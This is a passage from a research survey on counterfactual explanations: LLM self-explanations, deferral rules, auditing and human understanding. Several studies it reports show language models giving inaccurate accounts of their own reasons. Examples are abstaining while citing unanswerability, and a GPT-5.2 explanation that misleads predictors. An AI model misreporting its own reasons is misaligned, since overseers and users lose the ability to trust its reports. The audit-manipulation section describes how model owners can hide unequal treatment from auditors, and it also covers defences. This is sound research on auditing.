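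To get a self-generated counterfactual, a user asks a model for a decision and then asks how the input would have to change for the model to decide otherwise. Suppose a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as high-risk for heart disease. The user asks for a counterfactual, and the model replies that it would have rated him low-risk at 110. To check this, the user starts a new conversation and describes the same patient with a blood pressure of 110.

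Testing the rewritten input in a new conversation is essential, because the earlier conversation can change the model's answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models to rewrite school mathematics problems so that the answer would be a particular number. Llama 3.3 70B reached that number 13 per cent of the time when it solved its rewritten problems in a new conversation, and 61 per cent of the time when the earlier conversation, including the target, was still in context. On film reviews, keeping the earlier conversation in context lowered a DeepSeek model's success rate from 92 to 54 per cent.

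### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

Checking that a counterfactual is valid takes only one more run of the model, but checking that it is minimal requires knowing whether any smaller change would have worked. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) made this possible with three datasets that each contain every combination of a few features. The income dataset has 1,920 combinations of age and education, and the model predicts whether the person earns more than \$50,000. The house dataset has 1,600 combinations of floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, with a threshold of \$1.5 million. The heart disease dataset has 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

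They tested GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and two DeepSeek-R1 models. They ran each model on every combination, so they knew its whole decision boundary and could look up its decision on any counterfactual it proposed. The predictions didn't need to be correct, because the counterfactuals were about the model's decisions rather than people's actual incomes or heart health.

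They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaging the results. The excess distance of a counterfactual $z'$ for a case $z$ is

$$d(z, z') - d(z, z_{\min}),$$

where $z_{\min}$ is the closest case that the model decides differently. Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old with a high-school diploma, and the closest case with a high prediction is a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree. That is 5 steps up a 24-level education scale, a distance of 0.11. If the model instead proposes a 45-year-old with a master's degree, the distance is 0.23 and the excess is 0.12.

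Each model produced counterfactuals under two instructions. One simply asked for a change that would reverse the decision, and the other asked for the smallest such change and explained how to measure it. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Dataset | Valid, free choice | Valid, smallest change | Excess distance, free choice | Excess distance, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
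| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

When free to choose, the models made changes so large that they were almost certain to work. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over \$1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. Although o3 would have given that house a higher price, the answer provides almost no information about where o3's decision boundary lies. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually stopped short of the boundary, so most of their explanations were false.

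The low excess distances in the last column are less impressive than they look, because they cover only the valid counterfactuals, and a tiny change is valid mainly when the case was already close to the boundary. Mayne and colleagues also found that, across all three datasets, models gave a smallest valid change 2.9 per cent of the time when free to choose any change, and only 14.9 per cent when asked for the smallest. The trade-off between validity and minimality persisted when they reworded the instructions 20 ways for Llama and when they used other measures of distance.

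### Why models miss their own boundary

Mayne and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was that the boundary might move from run to run, making the task impossible. They reworded the income question 50 times and found that Llama's predictions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of its invalid counterfactuals, 91 per cent were invalid under all 50 wordings.

Another possible explanation was that the models might be bad at calculating distance. To test this, the researchers gave them a house and four alternatives and asked which was closest. The models trained to reason at length before answering scored 98 to 100 per cent, and the others 58 to 72 per cent. Errors in calculating distance may therefore explain some of the weaker models' failures, but they don't explain o3's. It scored 100 per cent on this test and still produced valid smallest changes less than half the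 time on every dataset.

The remaining possibility was that the models don't predict their own behaviour. The researchers read 30 samples of the reasoning that one DeepSeek model wrote before proposing a counterfactual. The reasoning measured distances correctly but never included a prediction of the model's own decision about the altered house, and it often referred to the boundary as if it belonged to another model. When the researchers gave the model a six-step plan that told it to imagine seeing each altered house in a new conversation, validity rose only from 21 to 23 per cent. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. This third explanation seems the most likely, though the evidence comes from one model on one dataset.

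Ordinary software would have found every smallest change that alters the model's decision in these datasets by trying the alternatives. So when a case has only a few features, a user with access to the model has little reason to rely on the model's own explanation.

### Larger models and more convincing prompts

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, covering subjects such as loans, income, financial tweets, film reviews, mathematics and the logical relation between sentences. With the simplest prompt, validity was mostly above 80 per cent on film reviews but never above 13 per cent on mathematics. In one example, Llama had to rewrite a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and Llama answered it with 26. Mathematics is a harder test than the others because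 the model has to reach one particular number, while a film review has only two possible verdicts.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and sentence pairs. Validity, called faithfulness in the paper, rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. On film reviews, the Llama models' average validity rose from 4 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 89 per cent at 70 billion.

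The other studies seem to disagree about whether larger models produce better counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and much of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues measured was among models smaller than that. The results of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues mostly favor larger models, although they write that smaller models tend to do better. With the simplest prompt, the larger version of a model had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons and lower validity in 5.

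Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal changes, yet the edits from their two largest models worked between 82 and 96 per cent of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. The results probably differ from those on the income and house data because the models were editing text. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes few letters but moves a review well past the decision boundary, while a small change to a floor area moves a house only slightly. Nobody can try every possible review, so they measured how close each edit was to the original, not to the smallest edit that would have worked.

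Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the model to list the words behind its decision and then change only those. In 15 of 20 settings, this gave the greatest overlap with the words that people had marked as evidence. They conclude that such explanations look more human but are less faithful. Their figures support a narrower claim, since validity averaged over all settings was 63 per cent with this prompt, 62 per cent with the plain one, and 65 per cent when the model could see its original decision while writing the edit. Validity fell relative to the plain prompt in the three largest Qwen models, for example from 94 to 83 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter version on film reviews. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues got mixed results from a similar prompt. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's validity on yes-or-no decisions from 90 to 47 per cent, but raised validity from 58 to 86 per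 cent for a small Mistral model on sentence pairs and from 0 to more than 70 per cent for a larger Mistral model on mathematics.

### What newer models know about themselves

The newest models tested in the three studies were o3 and GPT-4.1, both from April 2025, so it is unclear whether current models still miss their own boundaries by as much. Researchers have tested newer models on related tasks.

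Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied ordinary written explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five other models predicted each model's decision in a similar case, with and without its explanation of the original decision. They made 11 to 37 per cent fewer errors with the explanations. But in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the explanation led all five to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. It chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

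A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same decision by other models, even stronger ones. The researchers take this as a sign that models have some private knowledge of themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no evidence of such knowledge in a different test. They collected odd behaviours and measured which edits to the prompt removed them. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after they renamed two misleading variables.

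They then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Training substantially improved their predictions, even on new kinds of prompt. But when Qwen and Llama models were trained on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. The two results are compatible if a model is initially better than another model at predicting its own behaviour, but the other model can learn to predict it equally well from enough examples.

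### When the model itself escalates

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, let eight models make a prediction, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then choose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. If escalating costs $c_\ell$ and a wrong decision costs $c_w$, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below

$$1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If a mistake costs four times as much as escalating, this threshold is 75 per cent.

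DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models how accurate a simple rule was on each kind of case, but in the basic version they didn't mention costs. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100 per cent, so their estimated escalation rate would stay above half even if the rule were perfectly accurate. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, GPT-5-mini would therefore usually act and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate. If GPT-5-nano explained that it escalated because it was only 80 per cent sure, it would be leaving out its unusually high threshold, which is why it escalated when GPT-5-mini would usually have acted. The researchers did not ask the models for their reasons.

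A model might still be able to predict which cases it would escalate. The closest evidence concerns refusals of harmful requests. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a new conversation. Their predictions were right 80 to 96 per cent of the time overall, but only 56 to 79 per cent of the time on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Each request came in three wordings, so a model that refused one or two of them could have scored about 67 per cent by always predicting its more common response. The models did little better than that. A smallest counterfactual is a similar borderline case, because it changes the input only enough to change the decision.

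Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, come closest to testing a model's reasons for declining to answer a question. They gave three models true-or-false logic problems, all of which had an answer, and added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it about a third of the time. When asked whether they had chosen it because they weren't capable or because the problem was unanswerable, the models chose "unanswerable" in at least 94.6 per cent of cases. When the researchers removed the third option, the models got about 66 per cent of the same problems right.

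A true counterfactual would have been "I would have answered if you hadn't offered a third option", but the models could choose only between the two reasons given. Their doubt may also have been partly real. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so a score of 66 per cent is consistent with solving about a third of the problems and guessing the rest.

Wrong reasons matter more when other software acts on them. In *EARS* (2026), a specialised model that declines a task explains why, and the larger system uses the explanation to coordinate its other models. If the model cites a missing document but actually declined because of the request's wording, the system may waste time fetching the document.

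### The missing test

No study seems to have asked a model what change would have stopped it from escalating and then run it again on the changed case. Researchers could combine existing methods to do this. They could take the 1,920 income cases, tell a model that a mistake is four times as bad as escalating, and have it decide or escalate each case ten times. The results would map its deferral boundary. For each case the model usually escalates, the researchers would ask it for the smallest change that would have led it to decide the case itself, then run the changed case ten times in new conversations with the same instructions.

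As with flip rates, a single run could mislead, because a model may escalate a case in one run and decide it in the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations can also vary between runs, so the researchers should ask for each counterfactual several times too.

The map would give the excess distance of every valid counterfactual. Random edits of the same size would be the control. A second model that saw the same conversation could also propose counterfactuals. If these worked equally well, the first model's account would add nothing that an outsider couldn't infer.

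The researchers should also ask how much less or more serious a mistake would have to be, relative to escalating, for the model to choose differently. A well-calibrated model with a 70 per cent chance of being right should escalate when a mistake is four times as bad as escalating. It should not when a mistake is three times as bad, because the threshold for deciding the case itself then falls to 67 per cent. The best explanation may be "I would have decided this myself if mistakes had been less serious", which cannot be discovered by altering only the person's age and education.

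For tasks without a table of features, *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (Unlu, 2026) offers a useful design. Each request comes in four closely matched versions, for which the model should answer, ask for clarification, request access to something, or decline. For example, one request asks for second-quarter net revenue and includes a table with both net and gross figures. Without the word "net", the model should ask which figure the user wants. If a model hands this shorter request to a human, its counterfactual should be to specify net or gross, and running the longer request would show whether that was enough. Unlu's own results are weak evidence of how models normally behave, because there were only 32 items and the model could see the expected responses.

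## Auditing an explanation, now and after the system changes

The quickest way to check a language model's explanation is to run the model again on the altered case it proposed. The same test works for explanations from any other source, but it only shows that the change altered that decision at the time of the test. An auditor may also want to know whether a smaller change would have been enough, whether the altered case could exist, and whether other people get advice that is easier to follow. Answering these questions takes more work and usually more access.

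### The checks in order

| Check | What the auditor does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Reruns the full system on the altered case | Permission to submit test cases to the real system, including its deferral rule |
| Minimality | Searches for a smaller change that also works | Many test cases, or the model's internals |
| Plausibility | Compares the altered case with real ones | Training data with the true outcomes, or an expert in the field |
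| Randomness | Runs both versions many times | Repeated test cases that don't affect the live system |
| Similar people | Compares decisions on nearly identical cases | Past records, or permission to submit edited copies |
| Groups | Compares the changes that different groups need | Past records that include group membership |

For a deferral, the full system includes the threshold, the estimate of the expert's accuracy and anything else the deferral rule uses, such as the length of the expert's queue. If a lender shows the auditor only the model's score, the auditor can confirm that a higher income raises the score, but not that the model would then have decided the application instead of deferring it.

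An auditor can show that an explanation isn't minimal by finding one smaller change that works, but ruling out every smaller change is practical only when there are few features or the model has a simple form. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) names two ways a search can fail. A search returns a loophole if it recommends something the person can't do, and it has a blindspot if it finds nothing although a permitted change would work. Searches that don't cover every possibility are prone to blindspots, so their failure to find a change that would help is weak evidence that none exists.

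Randomness matters most near the boundary, where minimal counterfactuals lie. If a system keeps the altered case in all ten runs, its true deferral rate for that case could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 5 per cent takes about 60 runs with no deferrals. The test cases must stay out of the expert's real queue, because a longer queue could itself change the result.

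Comparing similar people can reveal influences that no edit to a file would show, such as which branch handled it. To compare groups, researchers usually measure the average effort refused members would need to change the decision, which *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) calls the burden. The paper also compares subgroups, because a group's average can hide differences within it. Suppose refused men need 6 units of effort on average, younger refused women 3 and older refused women 9. If there are as many younger refused women as older ones, the average for women is also 6, and the two sexes look equal.

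### Testing the wrong system

Artelt and colleagues take their counterfactuals from small decision trees that approximate the real deferral rule. If an auditor can't run the real rule and tests a counterfactual on the same tree instead, the counterfactual will always pass, because the method chose it to satisfy that tree.

Suppose a lender's system sends a file to a loan officer if the model is unsure, or if the applicant earns over £40,000 and has been in the job for less than a year. An applicant earns £30,000 and started work six months ago. The software generates 1,000 variations of the file, and the second condition changes the result for only 30 of them. A decision tree that checks only whether income is at least £43,000 could then be right about 97 per cent of the variations. The tree predicts that the model would have kept the file if the applicant had earned £43,000, but the system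 would still have sent it to the officer under the second condition. The 97 per cent is an average over all the variations, so it can be high even when the tree is wrong about the one variation used in the explanation.

*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) measures how often another approximation, ROAR-LIME, produces false counterfactuals. ROAR-LIME fits a linear formula near the case and looks for a counterfactual that would stay valid if the formula changed slightly. It returned an answer for every case, but on data about wine quality only 72.8 per cent of its counterfactuals were valid for the actual network, compared with 93 to 99.7 per cent on three other datasets. Of the valid wine counterfactuals, 93 per cent stayed valid after later changes to the network. That figure alone would make the method look reliable, but only 68 per cent of all requests on the wine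 data led to a counterfactual that worked both before and after a change.

### Counterfactuals with no support in the data

A counterfactual can be valid for the real system and still reflect nothing the model learned from real cases. A model gives a decision on every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, so it may approve a small pocket of cases for no good reason. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual in such a pocket unjustified. A counterfactual is justified if a path connects it to a correctly classified training case without the decision changing along the way.

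The procedure for finding pockets around a case starts with the nearest training case that the model correctly gives a different label. It generates many artificial cases within that distance, keeps those that get the same label as the training case, and links any two that are very close together. An artificial case is justified if a chain of links connects it to the training case. For those without such a chain, the search moves outwards to more distant training cases until each group of linked cases either reaches one or stops growing.

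Across five combinations of data and model, between 29 and 81 per cent of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The share was highest, at 81 per cent, for data about reoffending, where on average 27 per cent of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The share also depended on the model. For house prices, it was 63 per cent with one type of model and 29 per cent with another.

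These figures describe the counterfactuals a search could find, which may differ from those it does find. Laugel and colleagues therefore ran three counterfactual programs on the most exposed cases, where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The share of justified results was as low as 63 per cent on a small dataset about iris flowers, but 94 to 98 per cent on the reoffending data. The problem is real but probably less common than the first set of figures suggests. An auditor needs the training data to detect it, and the test was designed for data with few features.

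One remedy is to offer a real case as the counterfactual, since a correctly classified training case is justified by definition. The disadvantage is that a real case may be farther from the one being explained. On home-equity loan data, Kostrzewa and Zięba found that a nearest-neighbour method produced counterfactuals about twice as far away as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead trains the model in a way meant to make its counterfactuals plausible and possible to act on.

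### Models built to pass an audit

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a model's owner can hide unequal treatment from an audit based on counterfactuals. The attack works because the result of a search like that of Wachter and colleagues depends on its starting point. They trained networks for which a search from a person's real record ends at a large change, while a search from a slightly altered record ends at a small one. The owner makes this alteration, $\delta$, to the records of a favoured group before computing their explanations. In the paper's illustration, $\delta$ changes a man's age by half a year. An auditor who searches from the real records finds that men and women need changes of similar size.

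Training such a network takes two stages. The first is a search for a small $\delta$ that moves refused members of the favoured group towards approval while the network stays accurate. In the second, $\delta$ is fixed and the network is adjusted so that the changes recommended to the two groups are equally large on the real records, but those recommended to the favoured group become smaller once $\delta$ is added.

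They tried this on data about crime in American communities, where the disadvantaged group was communities with a black majority, and on German credit data, where it was women. The table gives the average distance to the counterfactual for two of the four search methods they tested:

| Data | Search | Disadvantaged group | Favoured group | Favoured group with $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
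| Crime | DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |
| Credit | Wachter | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 |
| Credit | DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 |

In the first row, the alteration made the favoured group's changes 20 times smaller, and the manipulated network was almost as accurate as an ordinary one (80.9 against 81.2 per cent). The other results were much weaker. On the credit data, where the search could alter only 7 features rather than 99, the changes shrank by about half. With DiCE on the crime data, the two groups' changes differed in size by 7 units even without $\delta$, so an auditor would have had some warning.

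Adding random noise to the record before searching was the best defence tested. It reduced the favoured group's advantage on the crime data to 1.2 times, and the manipulated network was only 75 per cent accurate. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller network also helped, though a network with a quarter of the parameters was less accurate. The minimality check addresses the problem more directly, because the small change exists whether or not a search from the real record finds it, and a search that covers every possibility would find it.

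The attack assumes that the owner knows which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because public agencies often publish their test procedures. They leave open whether a model trained to fool one search would fool another. An auditor could publish the method but draw new noise for every audit.

Later work describes simpler ways to mislead people. *SoK* (2023), a survey, reports that an owner who supplies the data for a fairness audit can choose records that hide the influence of a sensitive attribute, and that such practices are particularly hard to detect when the auditor only sees explanations through a remote service. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods can produce significantly different counterfactuals, so an owner may not need to tamper with anything. *Manipulation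 Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) warns that a provider can pick whichever explanation suits its interests. It would therefore be sensible to make owners commit to a method and its settings in advance, and to let auditors choose the records.

### When the model changes

An explanation can pass every check and still be false by the time somebody acts on it, because the model may have changed. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five networks on each of four datasets and made 200 changed versions of each network. They retrained some versions on resampled data or from a new random starting point, and gave others a different architecture or slightly altered weights. Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method stayed valid in only 52 to 68 per cent of tests, depending on the dataset. The method looks for the smallest change to a case that alters the decision, so the changed case is barely across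 the decision boundary, and a change to the model can easily put it back on the original side.

Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change*, propose BetaRCE, which moves a counterfactual further from the boundary until it is likely to survive. The owner first says what kinds of change to expect, such as retraining on resampled data, and trains $k$ new models accordingly. If $s$ of them give the altered case the desired decision, the software describes its uncertainty about the true survival rate with the distribution

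$$\text{Beta}(s + 0.5,\; k - s + 0.5).$$

The method accepts the counterfactual if the survival rate is at least $\delta$ with probability $\alpha$, where $\delta$ is now a probability that the owner chooses. Otherwise it searches further out. The main experiments used 32 models and an $\alpha$ of 95 per cent. For a $\delta$ of 90 per cent, the counterfactual has to survive under all 32 models, because a single failure reduces the lower bound on the survival rate from about 94 per cent to about 88 per cent. The owner can train the 32 models once and use them to check every applicant's counterfactual.

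On diabetes data, BetaRCE raised the share of counterfactuals that survived retraining on resampled data from 85 to 94 per cent, but the input changes they required were about a fifth larger. On the home-equity data, survival rose from 79 to 88 per cent, just short of the guaranteed 90, and the input changes were about 60 per cent larger. The guarantee covers only the kinds of model change that the owner named, and when Stępka and colleagues tested other kinds, survival sometimes fell by as much as 4 percentage points. Kostrzewa and Zięba's results are more reassuring. BetaRCE's counterfactuals survived 97 to 99 per cent of the time across all eight kinds of model change they tried.

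Some other guarantees are much less useful in practice. A method called APΔS certifies counterfactuals against small changes to a network's weights. On breast-cancer data, 94 per cent of its counterfactuals remained valid after such changes, but only 11 per cent remained valid after retraining from a new random starting point. The certificate was correct, but it would not cover a lender that retrains its model from scratch.

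More durable advice also takes more effort to follow. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that it steers people towards profiles that are common among successful applicants, who mostly come from the majority. They measured each group's burden by multiplying the effort the change required by the share of the group that the model refused. On most of the 36 datasets, the gap between groups was larger with more durable advice.

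They propose that owners share the work. An owner who retrains a model can usually produce several that are about equally accurate, and can choose one that honours earlier explanations. If each new model has a chance $p$ of approving an applicant who followed the advice, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent models does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 60 per cent and three models, this is about 94 per cent. But the formula applies to a single applicant, and the owner has to use one model for everyone, even though different applicants may need different models. Ganesh and colleagues therefore picked the model under which the most explanations still held in their experiments. Choosing from ten models helped most where the survival rate had been moderate, and made little difference where it had been near zero or already high. Choosing a model this way also doesn't help an applicant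 who takes the same advice to another lender.

### When only the deferral rule changes

An explanation of a deferral can become out of date even if the model and the case stay the same. Suppose a lender's model has an 84 per cent chance of deciding a file correctly and the loan officer has a 92 per cent chance. The lender subtracts a penalty for asking the officer from the officer's chance, and defers to the officer if the result is still above the model's chance. The penalty is 3.5 percentage points, plus 0.5 points for every quarter of an hour until the officer finishes the file. The officer finishes one file every quarter of an hour.

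On Monday, 12 files are waiting. This one would take 13 quarter-hours, so asking costs 0.10 and the officer is worth 0.82. The model keeps the file. On Friday, no files are waiting, so asking costs 0.04, the officer is worth 0.88, and the same file goes to the officer. The table adds two more changes that could happen on Friday:

| Situation | Value of asking the officer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
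| Monday, 12 files waiting | 0.82 | the model |
| Friday, no queue | 0.88 | the officer |
| Friday, but the officer is tired and only 87 per cent accurate | 0.83 | the model |
| Friday, but a second model is available that is worth 0.90 after costs | 0.88 | the second model |

A search that changes only the file could still find a counterfactual for Friday. If every £1,000 of income adds 0.05 to the log-odds that the model is right, and income doesn't affect the officer's accuracy, the model would have kept the file if the applicant had earned about £7,000 more. That is true, but the model kept the file on Monday without any extra income, so "an officer was free" is a better explanation. The matching counterfactual for Monday is that the file would have gone to the officer if seven or fewer files had been waiting.

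This also affects the validity check, because an auditor who tests Monday's explanation on Friday's system may wrongly conclude that it was false. The lender needs to record the state of the system with each decision, including the model version, the threshold, the queue length, the estimate of the officer's accuracy and the other models available. An auditor can then recreate Monday's conditions.

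Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best rule for a language model that passes queries to a queue of experts, whom they assume to be always right. With $b$ queries waiting at time $t$, the system should defer if the model's chance of being right is below

$$\tau_t(b) = 1 - \frac{M_t(b)}{c_e},$$

where $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $M_t(b)$ is the cost of adding one more query to the queue. That cost includes delays to queries that have not arrived yet, so the threshold depends partly on a forecast of future demand.

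Their system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, using only the queries that experts have reviewed. At first it assumes the model is always wrong, and its estimate of the model's accuracy rises as reviews come in. An early query may therefore go to an expert mainly because experts have reviewed too few queries at that level of confidence, and the same query might stay with the model a month later.

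The expert's skill can change within hours. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74 per cent of healthy scans in the early morning and 71.70 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore let the deferral rule depend on time. One version learns a separate rule for each position in a sequence of cases, and another also uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers.

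They tested both on photographs, chest X-rays and abusive posts, with simulated experts. For the photographs, they modelled the simulated experts' accuracy over a session on that of three real people, and the new rules beat a rule that ignores time by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. When they used these people's actual answers, the version with the recent record gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could be chance. The new rules also did better on the X-rays, but there they had exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

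Most of the gain on photographs came from the position in the session. Hiding the expert's recent record reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, although the record mattered more when the expert behaved unexpectedly. The model might therefore have kept a photograph because it came late in the session, and the counterfactual is that the model would have deferred it if it had arrived earlier. To check this, an auditor needs to know how one person's accuracy changes over a working day. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor workers, and want the records used only for the deferral decision. An auditor could work with records that leave out the worker's name.

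A lender can promise to approve anyone who reaches £45,000 within six months. Promising that the model will decide the file itself, rather than defer to an officer, would be much harder because the lender would have to ignore its queue and its officers' accuracy for six months.

### What people do with an explanation

Someone who knows what triggers human review may try to get it or avoid it. An applicant might hope for a sympathetic officer, while someone with a false document might not want a person to see the file. *Prediction without Preclusion* points out that the same test can reveal opposite problems. It is a bad sign in lending if a refused applicant can do nothing to get approved, and in content moderation if someone can easily get a blocked post accepted. A referral rule can have both problems at once.

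The risk is greatest when people can change an entry without changing what it is supposed to measure. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) considers job applicants who use tools to increase their activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. If many do so, activity stops indicating skill, and the employer's next model will learn to ignore it. Advice to increase activity then fails for everyone, including people who followed it honestly. Advice aimed at improving the skill itself stayed valid in a wide range of conditions.

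Unnecessary reviews also affect other people. In the Monday queue example, the file stayed with the model because 12 others were waiting. If five of those applicants had arranged reviews they didn't need, their reviews would have kept this file from the officer.

A broker who sees hundreds of explanations could map much of a lender's rule, because a minimal counterfactual gives a point almost exactly on the decision boundary, while an ordinary decision shows only which side a case is on. To make this harder, lenders can limit the number of explanations per application and round the figures, though they should round in the direction that keeps the advice valid. A deferral boundary that moves with the queue is harder to map. Lenders can also send a random share of ordinary files to an officer, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding review.

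The case for disclosure is still strong. Many people who want a human to look at their case have a good reason, such as a fact that the form had no room for. Secrecy is also least effective against those with the most to gain, who can learn the rule through repeated attempts or from insiders, while an ordinary applicant learns nothing from one refusal. If a rule works only while it is secret, the lender is probably relying on something that is easy to fake and should look for better evidence.

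If people could request a review, they would have much less reason to manipulate a file to get one, although the lender would need enough officers to meet the demand. For loans and medical decisions, giving the person the full explanation seems right. For fraud checks, where some people are trying to avoid scrutiny, it may be better to give only the general reason and let an independent auditor test the exact rule.

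## Whether people understand and decide better with these explanations

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Satisfaction is whether people like the explanation. Prediction is whether they can tell what the system will do in another case, and researchers often use it as a test of understanding. Decision accuracy is whether the final decision is right. Appropriate reliance is whether people follow the system when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong.

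A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing 100 loans and is right about 80 of them. A loan officer who always follows it is right 80 per cent of the time. A second officer, who follows 65 of its correct recommendations and overrules 15 of its 20 mistakes, is also right 80 per cent of the time, but only the second officer corrects any of the model's mistakes.

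The outcome that matters most also depends on who gets the explanation. When a model defers a loan application, the applicant needs to know what to correct or change, regardless of what the law entitles them to hear. The loan officer needs to make a good decision on the application. The manager who sets the threshold needs to predict which applications the model will defer and whether officers will handle them better than the model would.

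### Predicting how confident a model will be

People who understand a model's confidence score should be able to predict many of its deferrals under a reject option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022) tested explanations that show how changing a feature would raise or lower this score without changing the prediction (*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*). In one example, the model predicted with a confidence score of 91.5 per cent that a divorced or widowed service worker earned less than \$50,000. If the person had been married, the score would have been 43.6 per cent. The score is the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, so the model would still have given its answer a probability of about 72 per cent.

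The participants were 180 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half of them saw predictions about income, and the other half saw predictions about whether employees would leave their company. In each half, 30 people got no explanation, 30 got a table of counterfactual cases and 30 got a graph of how the score changed with one feature. Everyone then answered ten questions on which of three people the model would be most confident about. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and "not enough information" scored zero, so random guessing lost a point per question on average.

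The table gives the effect of each explanation compared with no explanation. An effect of 0 means that neither group tended to score higher, and 1 means that everyone with the explanation scored higher than everyone without it.

| Outcome | Income, table | Income, graph | Employees, table | Employees, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting confidence | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Trust in the model | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

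The effects on prediction are large, but the baseline was weak. The explanations covered the features that differed between the three people, while the group without explanations had to guess how the model worked. The experiment shows that people can read these explanations and apply them to new cases, but not that counterfactuals work better than other ways of giving people the same information.

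The evidence on trust is weaker than it looks. With 30 people per group, an effect of 0.21 should give a p-value of about 0.16, but Le and colleagues report one below 0.001. They most likely counted each person's eight trust ratings as coming from eight different people. The other three effects on trust would probably still be significant after correcting for this. Even so, more trust is not the same as appropriate reliance, and participants couldn't know whether the model deserved their trust because they had no way to tell whether its predictions were correct.

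Only the people who had seen explanations rated their satisfaction. They liked graphs better than tables for income, though this result may have the same statistical problem. There was no significant difference for employees. Neither format was significantly better for prediction. The experiment did not measure decision accuracy or appropriate reliance.

Participants also wrote down why they chose each answer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, analysed 1,112 of these comments from the two groups that saw explanations. Many people treated a counterfactual as an example to match, not as evidence of a trend. One participant had seen that the model was most confident an employee would leave at a daily pay rate of about 400. Asked to choose between employees on 200, 201 and 247, this person picked 247 because it was closest to 400. The right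 answer was 200, because lower pay made the model more confident.

Other participants declined to apply an explanation about a sales representative to a laboratory technician. They lost points because, in this simple model, lower pay affects every prediction in the same direction. But a counterfactual is only guaranteed to be true of the case it describes, so with a more complicated model these participants might have been right not to generalize.

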